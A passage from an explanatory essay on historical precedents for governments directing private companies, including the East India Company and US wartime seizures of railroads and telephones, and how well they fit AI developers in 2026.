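# Historical precedents for state direction of private technology companies, and how well they fit AI developers

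## What state direction means and how to test a comparison

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. So far they have largely decided for themselves what to build, when to release it and which uses to refuse. Whether they should keep doing so is now a political question, and people who debate it rely heavily on past cases in which a government took charge of a private company's work. These are cases of state direction, which is any means by which a government decides what a private company makes, sells, withholds or refuses, whether or not it owns the company.

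The proposals of 2026 differ widely. In June, President Donald Trump said that the federal government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a scheme in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Nationalization is the transfer of a private company, or control of its operations, to the state. Adam Thierer rejected any such government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses that the company would not allow.

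### The means of control

A government's lightest tool is informal guidance. An official calls the company or otherwise makes a preference known, and the company complies because it wants goodwill or fears harsher measures. No statute backs the request, so the company has no order to challenge in court.

Next, a government can use its purchasing power, by attaching conditions to what it buys or by refusing to buy. The harshest American version is the supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security, which shuts the supplier out of defence work. Reporting duties oblige a company to tell officials what it is doing. One form that matters for AI is pre-release access, which lets a government test a model before the public can use it. The company formally still decides whether to release the model, but an official who has seen it early can also object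 early.

Under licensing, a company needs permission before it acts. Charters were an old form of licensing. A state gave a company a monopoly or governing powers through a written grant, usually for a fixed term, and could renegotiate when the term ended. A consent decree, which is a court-approved settlement that binds a company to rules without a trial verdict, can have a similar effect.

A government can take an equity stake in a company, meaning that it holds shares. Ordinary shares may give it little influence, but a golden share, a small or symbolic holding with special rights such as a veto or a board seat, can give it a great deal. A government can also issue compulsory orders without owning any part of the company. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. The strongest forms of state direction are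 seizure, in which officials run the business temporarily while the owners keep their title, and permanent state ownership.

This ladder ranks the tools by their legal weight, which is a poor guide to how much a government decides. A state with a tenth of a company's shares and no vote may decide nothing, while a state that is a company's only customer may decide nearly everything without owning any shares. Several light tools together can transfer the same decisions as a takeover, which is why growing government control over a company that stays privately owned is called "soft nationalization". Asking which decisions have passed to the state is more useful than asking whether a company "has been nationalized".

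### AI developers in late 2026

A government would be using any of these tools on companies whose work is very expensive. Training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, as well as the data centres to house them and the electricity to run them.

AI developers get most of their money from private investors and paying customers, but they depend on other companies for computing capacity. Anthropic rents it from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft. These suppliers also own shares in the developers they serve. A government that wanted to stop a model could order the owner of the data centre to stop running it.

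There is also more than one company to direct. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI also train large models in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba train them in China. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. An order to an American company cannot remove copies that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

### Three uses of a precedent

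People bring up old cases for different purposes, and a case that serves one purpose well may be worthless for another.

Some people want precedents to help predict what states will do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe four paths: light regulation much like today's, a US national project to build advanced AI, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and an internationally agreed halt. They have seen no credible account of how light regulation would stay stable, since they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. They want researchers to study, among other questions, how private companies have usually developed national security technology.

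Predicting from precedent is less reliable than the chosen cases tend to make it look, because historians write about the companies that states took over and seldom about the important ones that governments left alone. A list of famous takeovers is therefore weak evidence of how often takeovers happen.

Others use history to argue about what states should do, which is a separate question from what they will do. Barnett and Scher think more state involvement is likely, but they would prefer the halt. They rate a US national project as high in the risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of locking in a bad political order, and low only in the risk of misuse. Thierer uses a historical pattern to argue against control. He writes for the R Street Institute that every major technological revolution sooner or later brings calls for far-reaching political control, always on the same grounds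 of safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth. Even if he is right, the fact that people keep making an argument does not show that it was wrong each time. Governments acted on some of those calls and rejected others, and the case against control has to rest on what happened afterwards.

The third use is to persuade by association. Ackerman describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Almost nobody thinks private individuals should own such weapons, so a reader who accepts the description has accepted most of the conclusion before hearing an argument for it. Opponents of state control can use "socialism" in the same way. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocks politicians who accused their opponents of socialism for years and now welcome federal stakes in private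 companies. He has a fair point about consistency, but the label doesn't help us judge whether the stakes are a good idea.

### How analogies mislead policy

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued that leaders use historical analogies to make decisions, as well as to justify them afterwards. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study how the United States came to intervene in Vietnam. He found that three analogies could account for the choices American leaders made: Korea, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Officials used these analogies to work out what kind of situation they faced and what would follow from each option. They often used them badly, which Khong attributes to the ordinary psychology of comparison. If he is right, a poor analogy for AI can do harm even in a closed meeting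 with no public to persuade.

The evidence on whether historical analogies persuade the public is mixed. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments in which 4,444 Americans read foreign policy scenarios where a president either did or did not justify a decision with a historical analogy. The analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Analogies worked better than appeals to a leader's gut feeling but no better than other rational justifications, such as citing experts, a finding repeated in the journal version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026). *Your Past is my Present* (Menon, Abramson and colleagues, 2025) tested the analogies that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, used in appealing for foreign help. They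 raised support for aid only in Israel, where people already thought their country was giving too little. Most likely, an analogy can persuade people who have no firm view or who already lean towards its conclusion. This is some reason to expect analogies to influence opinion about AI developers, since many people have yet to form a view on them, though participants in these experiments weren't asked about AI.

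Blair and colleagues draw on two older studies to explain why analogies go wrong. The historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers seize the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. Robert Jervis added in 1976 that people remember how an episode turned out but pay little attention to what caused it. An article in The Strategist, *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), illustrates the resulting error with comparisons between a peace deal over Ukraine and Munich. Anyone who makes that comparison implicitly assumes that the causes that mattered in 1938 are present again, and that the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, do not matter. Stating these assumptions explicitly makes the comparison much harder to defend.

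Matthijs Maas collected 55 such comparisons for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published in 2023 by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They include a brain, a slave, electricity and nuclear weapons, and each draws attention to different policies. Comparing AI to a nuclear weapon makes people think of arms races and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity makes them think of industry, wages and who gets access. Maas warns that settling on one metaphor hides the fact that others were available, that a metaphor may miss an important trait of the technology or supply one that it lacks, and that it can keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms.

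His example from the debate over releasing AI models shows the second danger. Computer security experts have long held that publishing a software flaw helps defenders, because they can then repair it. People applied that lesson to AI research. But some AI capabilities exploit weaknesses in society that may be slow and costly to repair, or impossible to repair, so publication does not necessarily favour defenders.

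The same review also cites evidence against overrating metaphors. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to prefer policing and punishment than people who read about it as a "virus", but most of the second group preferred them too.

It is hard to see how officials could give up analogies, but they can test them. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, offers a method, which Donato (2024) summarises for military readers in *A Framework for Foresight*. Before debating what to do, officials should list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. For each analogy, they should write down the likenesses and differences; May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. They should also ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May's model was John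 F. Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. His advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful, but the thought that a surprise air strike on Cuba would resemble Pearl Harbor helped to turn Kennedy against one. This single success does not prove that the method works, especially as it came more than twenty years before the method was written down.

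The first step is easy to try on AI developers. We know that private money pays for most of their work and that several companies in two countries compete. It is unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI can keep paying for their computing without government help. Many people presume that whoever controls a handful of companies controls the technology. Much of the case for state direction rests on that presumption, but the existence of downloadable models casts some doubt on it.

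### Five questions for every case

Similarities and differences between a precedent and AI developers are useful only if they concern what gave a government control over a company or caused it to lose that control. Five questions identify these factors.

1. Who paid? A government that financed the work from the start can often claim the results by contract. One that arrives late has to buy, regulate or take.
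2. Who had the expertise? If the people who understand the work are on the state's payroll, officials can give detailed orders and replace a manager who disobeys. If they all work for the company, seizing the buildings achieves little unless the staff cooperate.
3. Could the firm live without the state? It might need the government as a customer, a lender or a protector, or need its permission to trade at all. The dependence can also run the other way, when a state has no other supplier.
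4. What legal power did the government use, and what limited it? The limit might be a court, a legislature, a duty to pay compensation or an expiry date. A power that looks sweeping in the statute book can turn out to be narrow once a company resists.
5. What ended the control? Wars end, charters lapse, governments sell their shares and judges strike down orders. Sometimes nothing ends it. People who cite a takeover as a model often stop the story at the takeover, and so leave out how long the arrangement lasted and what it took to undo it.

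Writers on AI most often cite the following cases, the oldest of which are the East India Company and other chartered companies. The American cases are emergency seizures and compulsory orders, the atomic bomb project and the government monopoly that followed it, and the government's dealings with the Bell telephone system, the chipmakers and the defence contractors. The Chinese case is the recent campaign against platform companies such as Alibaba and Didi, which connect large numbers of users, sellers or drivers over the internet. Several countries have also been part-owners of companies they considered strategic. Since 2023, governments have been setting precedents with AI itself by trying to control how developers release their models and who may use them.

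## The East India Company and other chartered companies, 1600–1874

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600, for merchants who wanted to buy spices. Their successors came to govern most of India. Parliament gradually took charge of the Company between 1773 and 1858, giving ministers control of a business that private shareholders still owned. Writers who apply this history to AI discuss the Company's power and abolition at length, but most say little about this period.

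### What a charter granted

A charter was a bargain between a ruler and merchants. The ruler wanted a share of overseas trade but lacked the money and ships to pursue it, and the merchants would risk their own money only if the ruler kept competitors away. So the ruler gave them a monopoly on trade with part of the world, which cost the treasury nothing, along with powers that now belong to governments. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, list the powers to found colonies, run courts, mint coins, collect taxes, and make war and peace with non-European peoples. They call the companies that held these powers "company-states".

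The English East India Company acquired its powers over several decades. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, studied the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders. In 1600 the Company could make laws, punish offenders and use the Crown's ships to fight. It could raise its own forces from 1661 and mint its own money from 1677.

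A chartered company's monopoly depended on the state's willingness to enforce it. In the 1680s the East India Company took Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader, to court after the Admiralty stopped his ship on the Thames. The judges found for the Company, reasoning that the king alone controlled this trade, as he controlled war and peace. Even so, two years after the ruling the directors held that the authority of Crown and Parliament ended at the borders of England and Wales, and in 1689 they told their council in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India".

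Philip Stern argued in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company had been a governing body as well as a commercial one since the seventeenth century, and Phillips and Sharman adopt his view. Historians used to describe the Company as a trading business that acquired an empire by accident after 1757.

Elizabeth's charter ran for only fifteen years, and later charters were not secure either. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival company whose backers had offered the government a loan of £2 million, and the old company had to merge with it in 1709.

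### Taxes and an army in Bengal

In 1757 the Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, who was in no position to refuse, granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. According to Srivastava, it could now tax ten million people, twice the population of England. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company received between five and six million pounds a year and had an army of fifty thousand.

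Because the grant came from the Mughal emperor, it was unclear whether Bengal belonged to the Company or to the Crown. In 1767 the directors denied that the British public had any claim on the taxes. Parliament opened an inquiry, and the Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year instead of settling the question. Two years later the Crown asked the Company to give the commander of a royal ship a vote in its councils in India. The directors refused, but let him join their discussions of war and peace only when the king's forces were involved.

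### The loan of 1773

The Company soon could not afford the annual payment. It had fought expensive wars, its officials were corrupt, Dutch smugglers had taken its American tea trade, and a famine in 1769 and 1770 had killed a large part of Bengal's population. When a banking crisis struck in 1772, the directors asked the government to rescue the Company.

The prime minister, Lord North, lent the Company £1.4 million and attached conditions, which Parliament enacted as the Regulating Act of 1773. Parliament named Warren Hastings, a Company official, as the first governor-general and sent royal judges to Calcutta. It also capped the dividend until the Company repaid the loan and made the directors show ministers the letters they received from India. A separate law, the Tea Act, helped the Company sell its surplus tea in America and provoked the Boston Tea Party.

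The directors fought hardest over appointments. As Srivastava notes, a letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for a war to start and end, so whoever chose the officials largely set the policy. The Company said it would rather go without the loan than accept the terms. Parliament also resolved that the Company's civil and military powers "of right belong to the State", but North did not press the question of who owned Bengal. He left the trade monopoly in place too, because it was the main way that Indian money reached Britain.

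### How the Board of Control worked

Ministers tried to go much further in 1783 with a bill to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The directors protested that this amounted to seizing their property. The bill passed the Commons, but George III got the House of Lords to reject it and dismissed the ministers. William Pitt the Younger replaced them, and in 1784 he obtained much of the same control while letting the Company keep its property, directors and name.

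Pitt's India Act created a Board of Control of six commissioners, among them the chancellor of the exchequer and a secretary of state. The Board owned no shares and employed nobody in India, but it controlled the directors' correspondence with India. The directors had to show it the letters they received from India about government, war or revenue, and every reply they meant to send. The Board could approve a draft or rewrite it, and the directors had to send the rewritten version as their own. If they were slow to write about something, the Board could write the letter for them. Orders about war, peace and diplomacy went through a secret committee of no more than three directors, who passed them on without telling their colleagues. The shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved.

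The directors kept control of the Company's commerce and most of its appointments. The appointments gave them a reason to cooperate, since a post in India could make a family rich. When the directors resisted, ministers could change the law. In 1788 the directors refused to pay for regiments that the Board wanted to send to India, and Parliament passed an act declaring that the Board could make them pay. But the directors sometimes won, as in 1844, when they recalled Lord Ellenborough, a governor-general whom the cabinet wanted to keep.

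The Board had authority over the Company but relied on its expertise. Clerks at the Company's London headquarters, later including the philosopher John Stuart Mill, read the reports from India and drafted the replies, and the Board mostly corrected their drafts. Even the directors knew only what people in India told them, and governors-general could start a war and report it afterwards. Srivastava found that after the 1784 act the directors admitted in letters to Calcutta that they could not work out from London which offices to abolish, and left the first decision to the officials there.

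Prosecution achieved less than this paperwork. The House of Commons impeached Hastings, and the Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him. The politician and philosopher Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, argued that Parliament had never given the Company absolute power, because no legitimate government could. Parliament later wrote a similar principle into law.

### From trader to administrator, 1813–1874

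From 1793 Parliament renewed the charter for twenty years at a time. In 1813 it opened the India trade to other British merchants but left the Company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China. The same act affirmed the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories, which settled the question that North had avoided forty years earlier. In 1833 Parliament ended the remaining monopoly and ordered the Company to stop trading. The Company continued to administer India in trust for the Crown.

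Parliament compensated the shareholders for this by guaranteeing them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, charged to the taxpayers of India, and by providing that the state could buy out the stock from 1874 at twice its face value. In 1853 Parliament renewed the charter again and let the Crown appoint six of the eighteen directors. It also opened the Indian civil service to competitive examination, so the directors lost most of the appointments that Pitt had left them.

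The Indian rebellion of 1857 discredited what remained of the arrangement, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. Lord Stanley, the last president of the Board of Control, became the first secretary of state for India. The Company continued to pay dividends until 1874, when the state bought out its shareholders on the timetable set in 1833 and dissolved the Company.

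### The Dutch and Hudson's Bay companies

The Dutch state was closer to its company from the beginning. In 1602 the States General, the republic's assembly, merged several competing firms into the Dutch East India Company and gave it a monopoly for twenty-one years. In the seventeenth century the company had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas, according to Phillips and Sharman. The Dutch never created a body like the Board of Control. Members of the same city elites sat in government and on the company's boards, and the state kept extending the charter.

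A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 ruined the Dutch company. After a revolution backed by French troops, the new Batavian Republic replaced the directors with a state committee in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799. The state took over the company's colonies and debts. This was an ordinary nationalization of a bankrupt firm by a new regime. Britain took control of its own East India Company in stages, moving the important decisions to ministers long before it abolished the Company's rule.

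The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, lost its governing powers without the state acquiring the business. It governed a vast part of what is now Canada until 1870, when it gave up the territory for £300,000 and some land. It then carried on as a retailer into the twenty-first century.

Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states declined because governing large populations consumed the profits of trade, while European states acquired the taxes and navies to run empires themselves. They also argue that French, Portuguese and Danish monarchs failed to copy the English and Dutch companies because the monarchs would not leave management alone or protect investors' money. If this carries over to AI, a government that still needs private capital has a reason to limit its interference, and a takeover becomes more likely once the government can develop AI itself.

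### The Company in arguments about AI

The fullest recent comparison between the Company and today's large technology companies is William Dalrymple's New York Times essay of August 2026, which DT Next reprinted as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, argues that a company can outgrow the state that created it, buy influence over its legislature, and become so important that the state has to rescue it. In his account, the Tea Act, written to deal with the Company's unsold stock, led to Britain's loss of thirteen colonies. He sees the large technology companies on the same path. SpaceX launches about three-quarters of everything that goes into orbit, and in 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, declined to provide satellite coverage near Crimea, reportedly thwarting a Ukrainian naval drone operation.

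Dalrymple grants that these companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. He concludes that "States can master corporations", citing the Company and China's treatment of Alibaba as proof, and he thinks Western governments lack only the nerve. He also cites the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic for refusing some military uses, but he sees the difficulty with that example. In 1773 Parliament stepped in to restrain a company's violence, whereas the Trump administration wanted to remove restraints that a company had placed on itself. So what a government wants the company to do matters just as much as its political nerve.

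Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, uses the Company as a warning about the status given to AI executives. His July 2026 Bloomberg column, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, begins with a G7 summit where national leaders treated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind like peers. He adds that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one congressional primary in New York. Mukunda argues that power is zero-sum, so elected leaders lose whatever power the executives gain, and that the executives' power should be limited now.

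Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, also cite the Company but reject the zero-sum view. They classify dealings between states and AI companies by which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. Governments subsidise AI developers and give them priority access to chips, and the developers supply governments with surveillance and military tools. The Company's history supports their view more than Mukunda's, because for most of its existence the Company and the British state strengthened each other while Indians lost power.

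In a post on his site, Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall compares today's technology billionaires with the "nabobs", Company men who came home from India with huge fortunes. He writes that they bought seats in Parliament and drove up the cost of being rich, and that people feared they would destabilise society. His comparison concerns private wealth more than the Company's legal powers, so many of the objections to the other comparisons don't apply to it.

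Two other writers use the Company's history to make points that have little to do with nationalization. The political scientist Allison Stanger coined the phrase "AI Raj" for private firms that take over public functions. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), she objects to secret government review of AI models as well as to corporate control, and wants libraries and other civic bodies to run their own AI systems. The law professor Zephyr Teachout treats the Company as a monopoly problem. In *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* (2026), she presents the Boston Tea Party as a revolt against a bailout for a firm that was too big to fail.

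Opponents of state involvement can also draw on this history. *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) uses Adam Smith's attack on the Company to argue against government shareholdings in AI companies. Smith mocked the Company for regarding "the character of the sovereign as but an appendix to that of the merchant". On this reading, the danger was mixing public power with private profit, and a government that both regulates AI companies and owns shares in them repeats the mistake.

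### Checking the figures

Dalrymple writes that around 40 per cent of members of Parliament held Company shares at the time of the 1773 rescue. Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s held Company stock or were paid by it. These figures cannot both be right for the same moment, because Mukunda's group also includes members on the Company's pay and so should be at least as large as Dalrymple's. In a House of 558 members, the figures differ by more than eighty people. Neither writer explains how the members were counted.

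Dalrymple also says that about one in twenty members of Parliament sat on the Company's board. That cannot be true of a single year, because it would mean about twenty-eight people from the Commons alone, and the board had only twenty-four directors. The figure may be a total for a longer period.

Whichever figure for shareholding members is closer, the Company did not control the Commons. Srivastava records that in 1773 the Commons voted by a wide margin that all territory acquired by British subjects belonged to the Crown. Parliament also imposed the Regulating Act against the directors' protests. The Company's supporters did make some gains, since North softened his demands and Parliament cleared Clive of wrongdoing. But a member who held shares had good reason to want the Company rescued and its managers supervised. Shareholding was therefore a poor guide to how he would vote on state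 control, and comparing it with modern lobbying budgets tells us little.

Sources also differ on the size of the Company's army. Dalrymple gives 200,000 men by 1803 and Mukunda gives 260,000 without a date, and both say this was about twice the size of the British army. Srivastava says only that by 1800 the Company used a larger force than England's. The dates matter more than the totals. Clive claimed 50,000 men in 1769, when the Company was at its most independent, and by 1803, the date of Dalrymple's figure, the Board of Control had been supervising the Company for nineteen years.

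*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a law review essay, makes an even less reliable claim, that the Company controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century. Srivastava puts the English share of Asian trade at two-thirds in 1820, but Asian trade was much smaller than global trade, and by then other British merchants could also trade with India.

### Whether AI developers hold delegated powers

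The charters delegated sovereignty, giving private companies some of the state's own power to command people. AI developers have no such power. They cannot tax or imprison anyone, and none has a legal monopoly. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's terms can use Google's models, whereas a farmer in Bengal could not choose another tax collector. Stanger objects that users have no real exit, because they cannot take their history with one company's system to a competitor. That is a good argument for making such histories portable, but finding it inconvenient to switch companies is very different from being governed by one.

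In his newsletter, Thoughts in Between, the British investor Matt Clifford raised a similar doubt about an essay comparing the Company with Facebook, pointing out that the Company's power came from its ability to use violence on a large scale. *Silicon Sovereigns* concedes that today's technology companies may lack the Company's economic and military power, but suggests that their cultural and political influence is greater. That may be true, but people can ignore or resist influence more easily than they can an army.

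AI developers do have discretion over matters that many people would expect a government to decide. In Stanger's example, Anthropic declined in April 2026 to release its most capable model and offered it only to about fifty vetted partners. Nobody delegated that decision to Anthropic. It could decide because it owned the model and no law dictated the choice. A legislature can end such discretion by passing a law, without first having to recover a power it gave away or determine the legal force of a Mughal emperor's grant.

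The British state also had an easier task because the Company needed a new charter every twenty years, and ministers could set terms each time. AI developers have no such charter to renew, because incorporation has become routine. American states once granted corporate charters one at a time, and Teachout puts the number of corporations in 1800 at about 319. By the 1860s almost any business could incorporate by filling in forms and paying a fee. A government that wants regular occasions to bargain with an AI developer must find them elsewhere, such as in its own contracts or in permits for data centres.

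The Company also needed a loan from the state in 1773, which gave Parliament an opportunity to intervene. A government would have the same opportunity with an AI developer only if the developer lost its private funding and asked for a rescue. The 1773 loan is a useful precedent for that situation, but a weak one for a developer that can fund itself.

Distance was the great obstacle to controlling the Company in India, but it hardly matters for AI, because an American official can reach a developer's head office within hours. Officials' ignorance is a more serious problem. Singh and Reuel mention that OpenAI refused to disclose the size, hardware or training method of its GPT-4 model. Officials who cannot judge for themselves what a model can do depend on the developer's staff, much as the Board depended on the Company's clerks, though the Board at least had a legal right to the Company's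 papers.

### Privateers and merchant captains

Writing in UnHerd as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, the AI consultant Elliot Leavy (2026) prefers to compare AI developers to privateers and merchant captains of the eighteenth century, who, he argues, could make money only as long as they served the Crown. A privateer was a privately owned warship with a government licence to attack enemy shipping and keep part of what it captured. Leavy says that a company that puts its own values first becomes "a pirate ship to be scuttled". He expects the arrangement to be temporary, because states eventually build their own navies.

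This comparison shows how quickly a state can turn on a private partner, which the Company's story does not. It also fits Phillips and Sharman's account of states that stopped delegating once they could act for themselves. The main European powers renounced privateering in 1856, long after they had built strong navies. But a privateer without a licence was a criminal and could be hanged, whereas an AI developer without a defence contract is an ordinary business that has lost one customer. Leavy's choice between serving the state and being destroyed holds only if the government is willing to use much harsher powers than its control over its own purchases.

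### What the jump to 1858 leaves out

Dalrymple skips from Hastings's acquittal in 1795 to the rebellion of 1857, and counts three parliamentary interventions before Britain had the Company under control. Parliament passed major acts on the Company's powers in 1773, 1784, 1793, 1813, 1833, 1853 and 1858. Mukunda covers the period from the 1770s to the takeover in two sentences. Marshall, by contrast, explains in a second post on Talking Points Memo that the British "regulated and nationalized in stages", until the government decided policy while shareholders still collected the profits. His outline, which also describes soft nationalization well, is the most accurate of the group, though he disclaims any deep expertise.

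The East India Company's history suggests that an early sign of state control over AI developers could be a small office with the right to read a company's plans and change them, while the company keeps its owners, managers and profits. Readers who don't know the middle of that history will expect control to come through a dramatic seizure after a catastrophe.

The omission also shifts blame from the state to the Company. Richard Wellesley, who was governor-general in 1803, when the Company's army reached the size that Dalrymple quotes, had sat on the Board of Control. The directors complained about the cost of his wars. The rebellion of 1857 came after more than seventy years of state direction, and one of its causes was the 1856 annexation of the Indian state of Awadh, which the government in London had approved. Ministers used their control of the Company largely to pursue the same empire.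 Anyone who wants the state to restrain AI developers has to explain why the state's aims would differ from the developers' aims.

The takeover did not give Indians a say in their government either. They paid the dividends that compensated the shareholders, and Dalrymple acknowledges that the exploitation continued. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* applies Stanger's argument from India's perspective and warns about dependence on foreign companies for information, infrastructure and money. If the US government took over American AI developers, a country in that position would depend on a foreign government instead of a foreign company.

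## Emergency seizures and compulsory orders in the United States, from 1917

President Woodrow Wilson took over the American telephone system five weeks after a congressman introduced the bill authorizing it, whereas Parliament had needed most of a century to take charge of the East India Company. Wilson returned the system a year later, by which time his government had also run the railroads and the radio stations. Later presidents have had narrower powers. The Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and a year later Congress let a general power to requisition property lapse. The main law that remains is the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026.

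### The railroads, 1917–1920

By the end of 1917, trains carrying war supplies to the Atlantic ports had brought the rail network close to collapse. Years of bad management and tight federal limits on rates had already weakened the railroads. The Army Appropriations Act of 1916 let the president take control of them in wartime, and Wilson did so on 28 December 1917. The Federal Control Act set the terms in March 1918. The owners kept their title and received a yearly rent based on their average operating income over the three years to June 1917.

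Wilson put William McAdoo, his treasury secretary and son-in-law, in charge of the railroads. According to Janson and Yoo's *The Wires Go to War* (2013), a study of the wartime takeovers, McAdoo was determined to avoid strikes. He raised wages, extended the eight-hour day to all rail workers and encouraged collective bargaining. He also raised rates by 28 per cent, but the railroads still ran at a large deficit.

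The Federal Control Act allowed government control of the railroads to continue for twenty-one months after the war. The owners did not press for an early end, because McAdoo had allowed them higher rates than the peacetime regulator, and the unions liked their new wages. The businesses that shipped goods by rail wanted the old regulator back. Wilson forced a decision by announcing that he would return the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920. Congress then guaranteed the owners a return of 5.5 per cent for two years and let them pool their traffic if the regulator agreed. The railroads left government control with more protection from competition than they had before.

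### The telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919

The telephone companies were in much better health. The largest, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), owned the Bell System. Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had wanted the Post Office to own the wires since 1913, when the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system.

The war gave Burleson a better argument. In June 1918 he told Congress that the government had to keep spies off the network and that a labour dispute threatened to paralyse much of it. Telegraph operators had twice called and then postponed a strike. Wilson assured Congress that he would use the power only if there was a strike, and the House passed the resolution 222 to 4. The resolution let the president take over the wires when he thought national security required it, and ended his control when a peace treaty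 was ratified. Wilson signed the resolution on 16 July. Six days later, without waiting for a strike, he ordered the takeover to begin on 31 July.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network. Burleson summoned AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, to Washington. Many people expected him to fire Vail, but the two men got on well, and Burleson came to rely on Vail as his confidential adviser on telephones. On 1 August Burleson ordered everyone in the industry to stay in their jobs and report to the same bosses as before. In December he handed daily operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives.

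The terms were generous. The government agreed to maintain AT&T's dividend of eight dollars a share, pay its taxes, set aside money for wear on its equipment and cover any losses. Janson and Yoo conclude that this guaranteed AT&T its previous rate of return while the government carried all the risk. Buying the company would have been far more expensive. A wartime paper held by the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, valued the Bell System's property at about $1.2 billion. Its writer thought cost was the public's main objection to keeping the system permanently, and that yearly payments to the owners were a way to avoid this problem.

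Burleson did use his power to dismiss people, but against a smaller company. He wanted the Commercial Cable Company and its rival Western Union to run their Atlantic cables as one system. When Clarence Mackay, the head of Commercial Cable, refused, Burleson removed him and his directors from running the cables and gave the work to Western Union. Mackay's company kept resisting, so in March 1919 Burleson put a member of the operating board in charge of it.

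Burleson wanted the telephone companies to combine too. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T had promised in 1913 to stop buying its direct competitors. Burleson now ordered competing companies to draw up merger plans, and he approved thirty-four mergers. Vail had long argued for a single national system, and under government control he got much closer to one.

### Who paid for the wires, and why Congress gave them back

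Burleson raised rates, although supporters of public ownership had promised lower ones because the government would not need a profit. Within a month he let companies charge new customers between $5 and $15 for a connection, calling the fee a war measure to save labour and materials. After the armistice he cut it to $3.50 but kept it, now justifying it as sound business. AT&T had wanted such a fee for years. He then raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent and approved increases in local rates. The increases totalled about $50 million.

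State regulators, who normally set local rates, won injunctions in ten states. On 2 June 1919, the Supreme Court overturned them by eight votes to one in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*. The Court held that Congress had taken over the network under its war power, so the federal government could set local rates. The system lost money even with the higher rates, and the Treasury had to pay the companies just over $13 million.

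By the summer of 1919 almost everyone involved wanted the wires back in private hands. The state regulators had lost their authority over rates. The unions had found the government harder to fight than a private employer, because Burleson treated any strike as illegitimate. AT&T wanted to resume its own expansion plans. The resolution's sponsor, Representative James Aswell, said he owed Congress an apology if government control meant higher rates. Congress voted to end government control, and the companies took back their networks at midnight on 31 July.

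AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, explained the losses more charitably than Burleson's critics did, telling Congress that wages and the price of copper had soared and that rates had not kept up. A private owner would have faced the same costs, so the deficit is weak evidence that officials managed the network badly. Kingsbury also said that Burleson had not interfered in AT&T's operations.

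### The Navy and the radio industry

Wilson took over radio on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war, under a 1912 law that let him close or take control of any station in wartime. The Navy ran the industry much more harshly than Burleson ran the telephones. It absorbed more than fifty commercial stations, shut the rest, and ordered amateurs to take down their antennas and seal their equipment.

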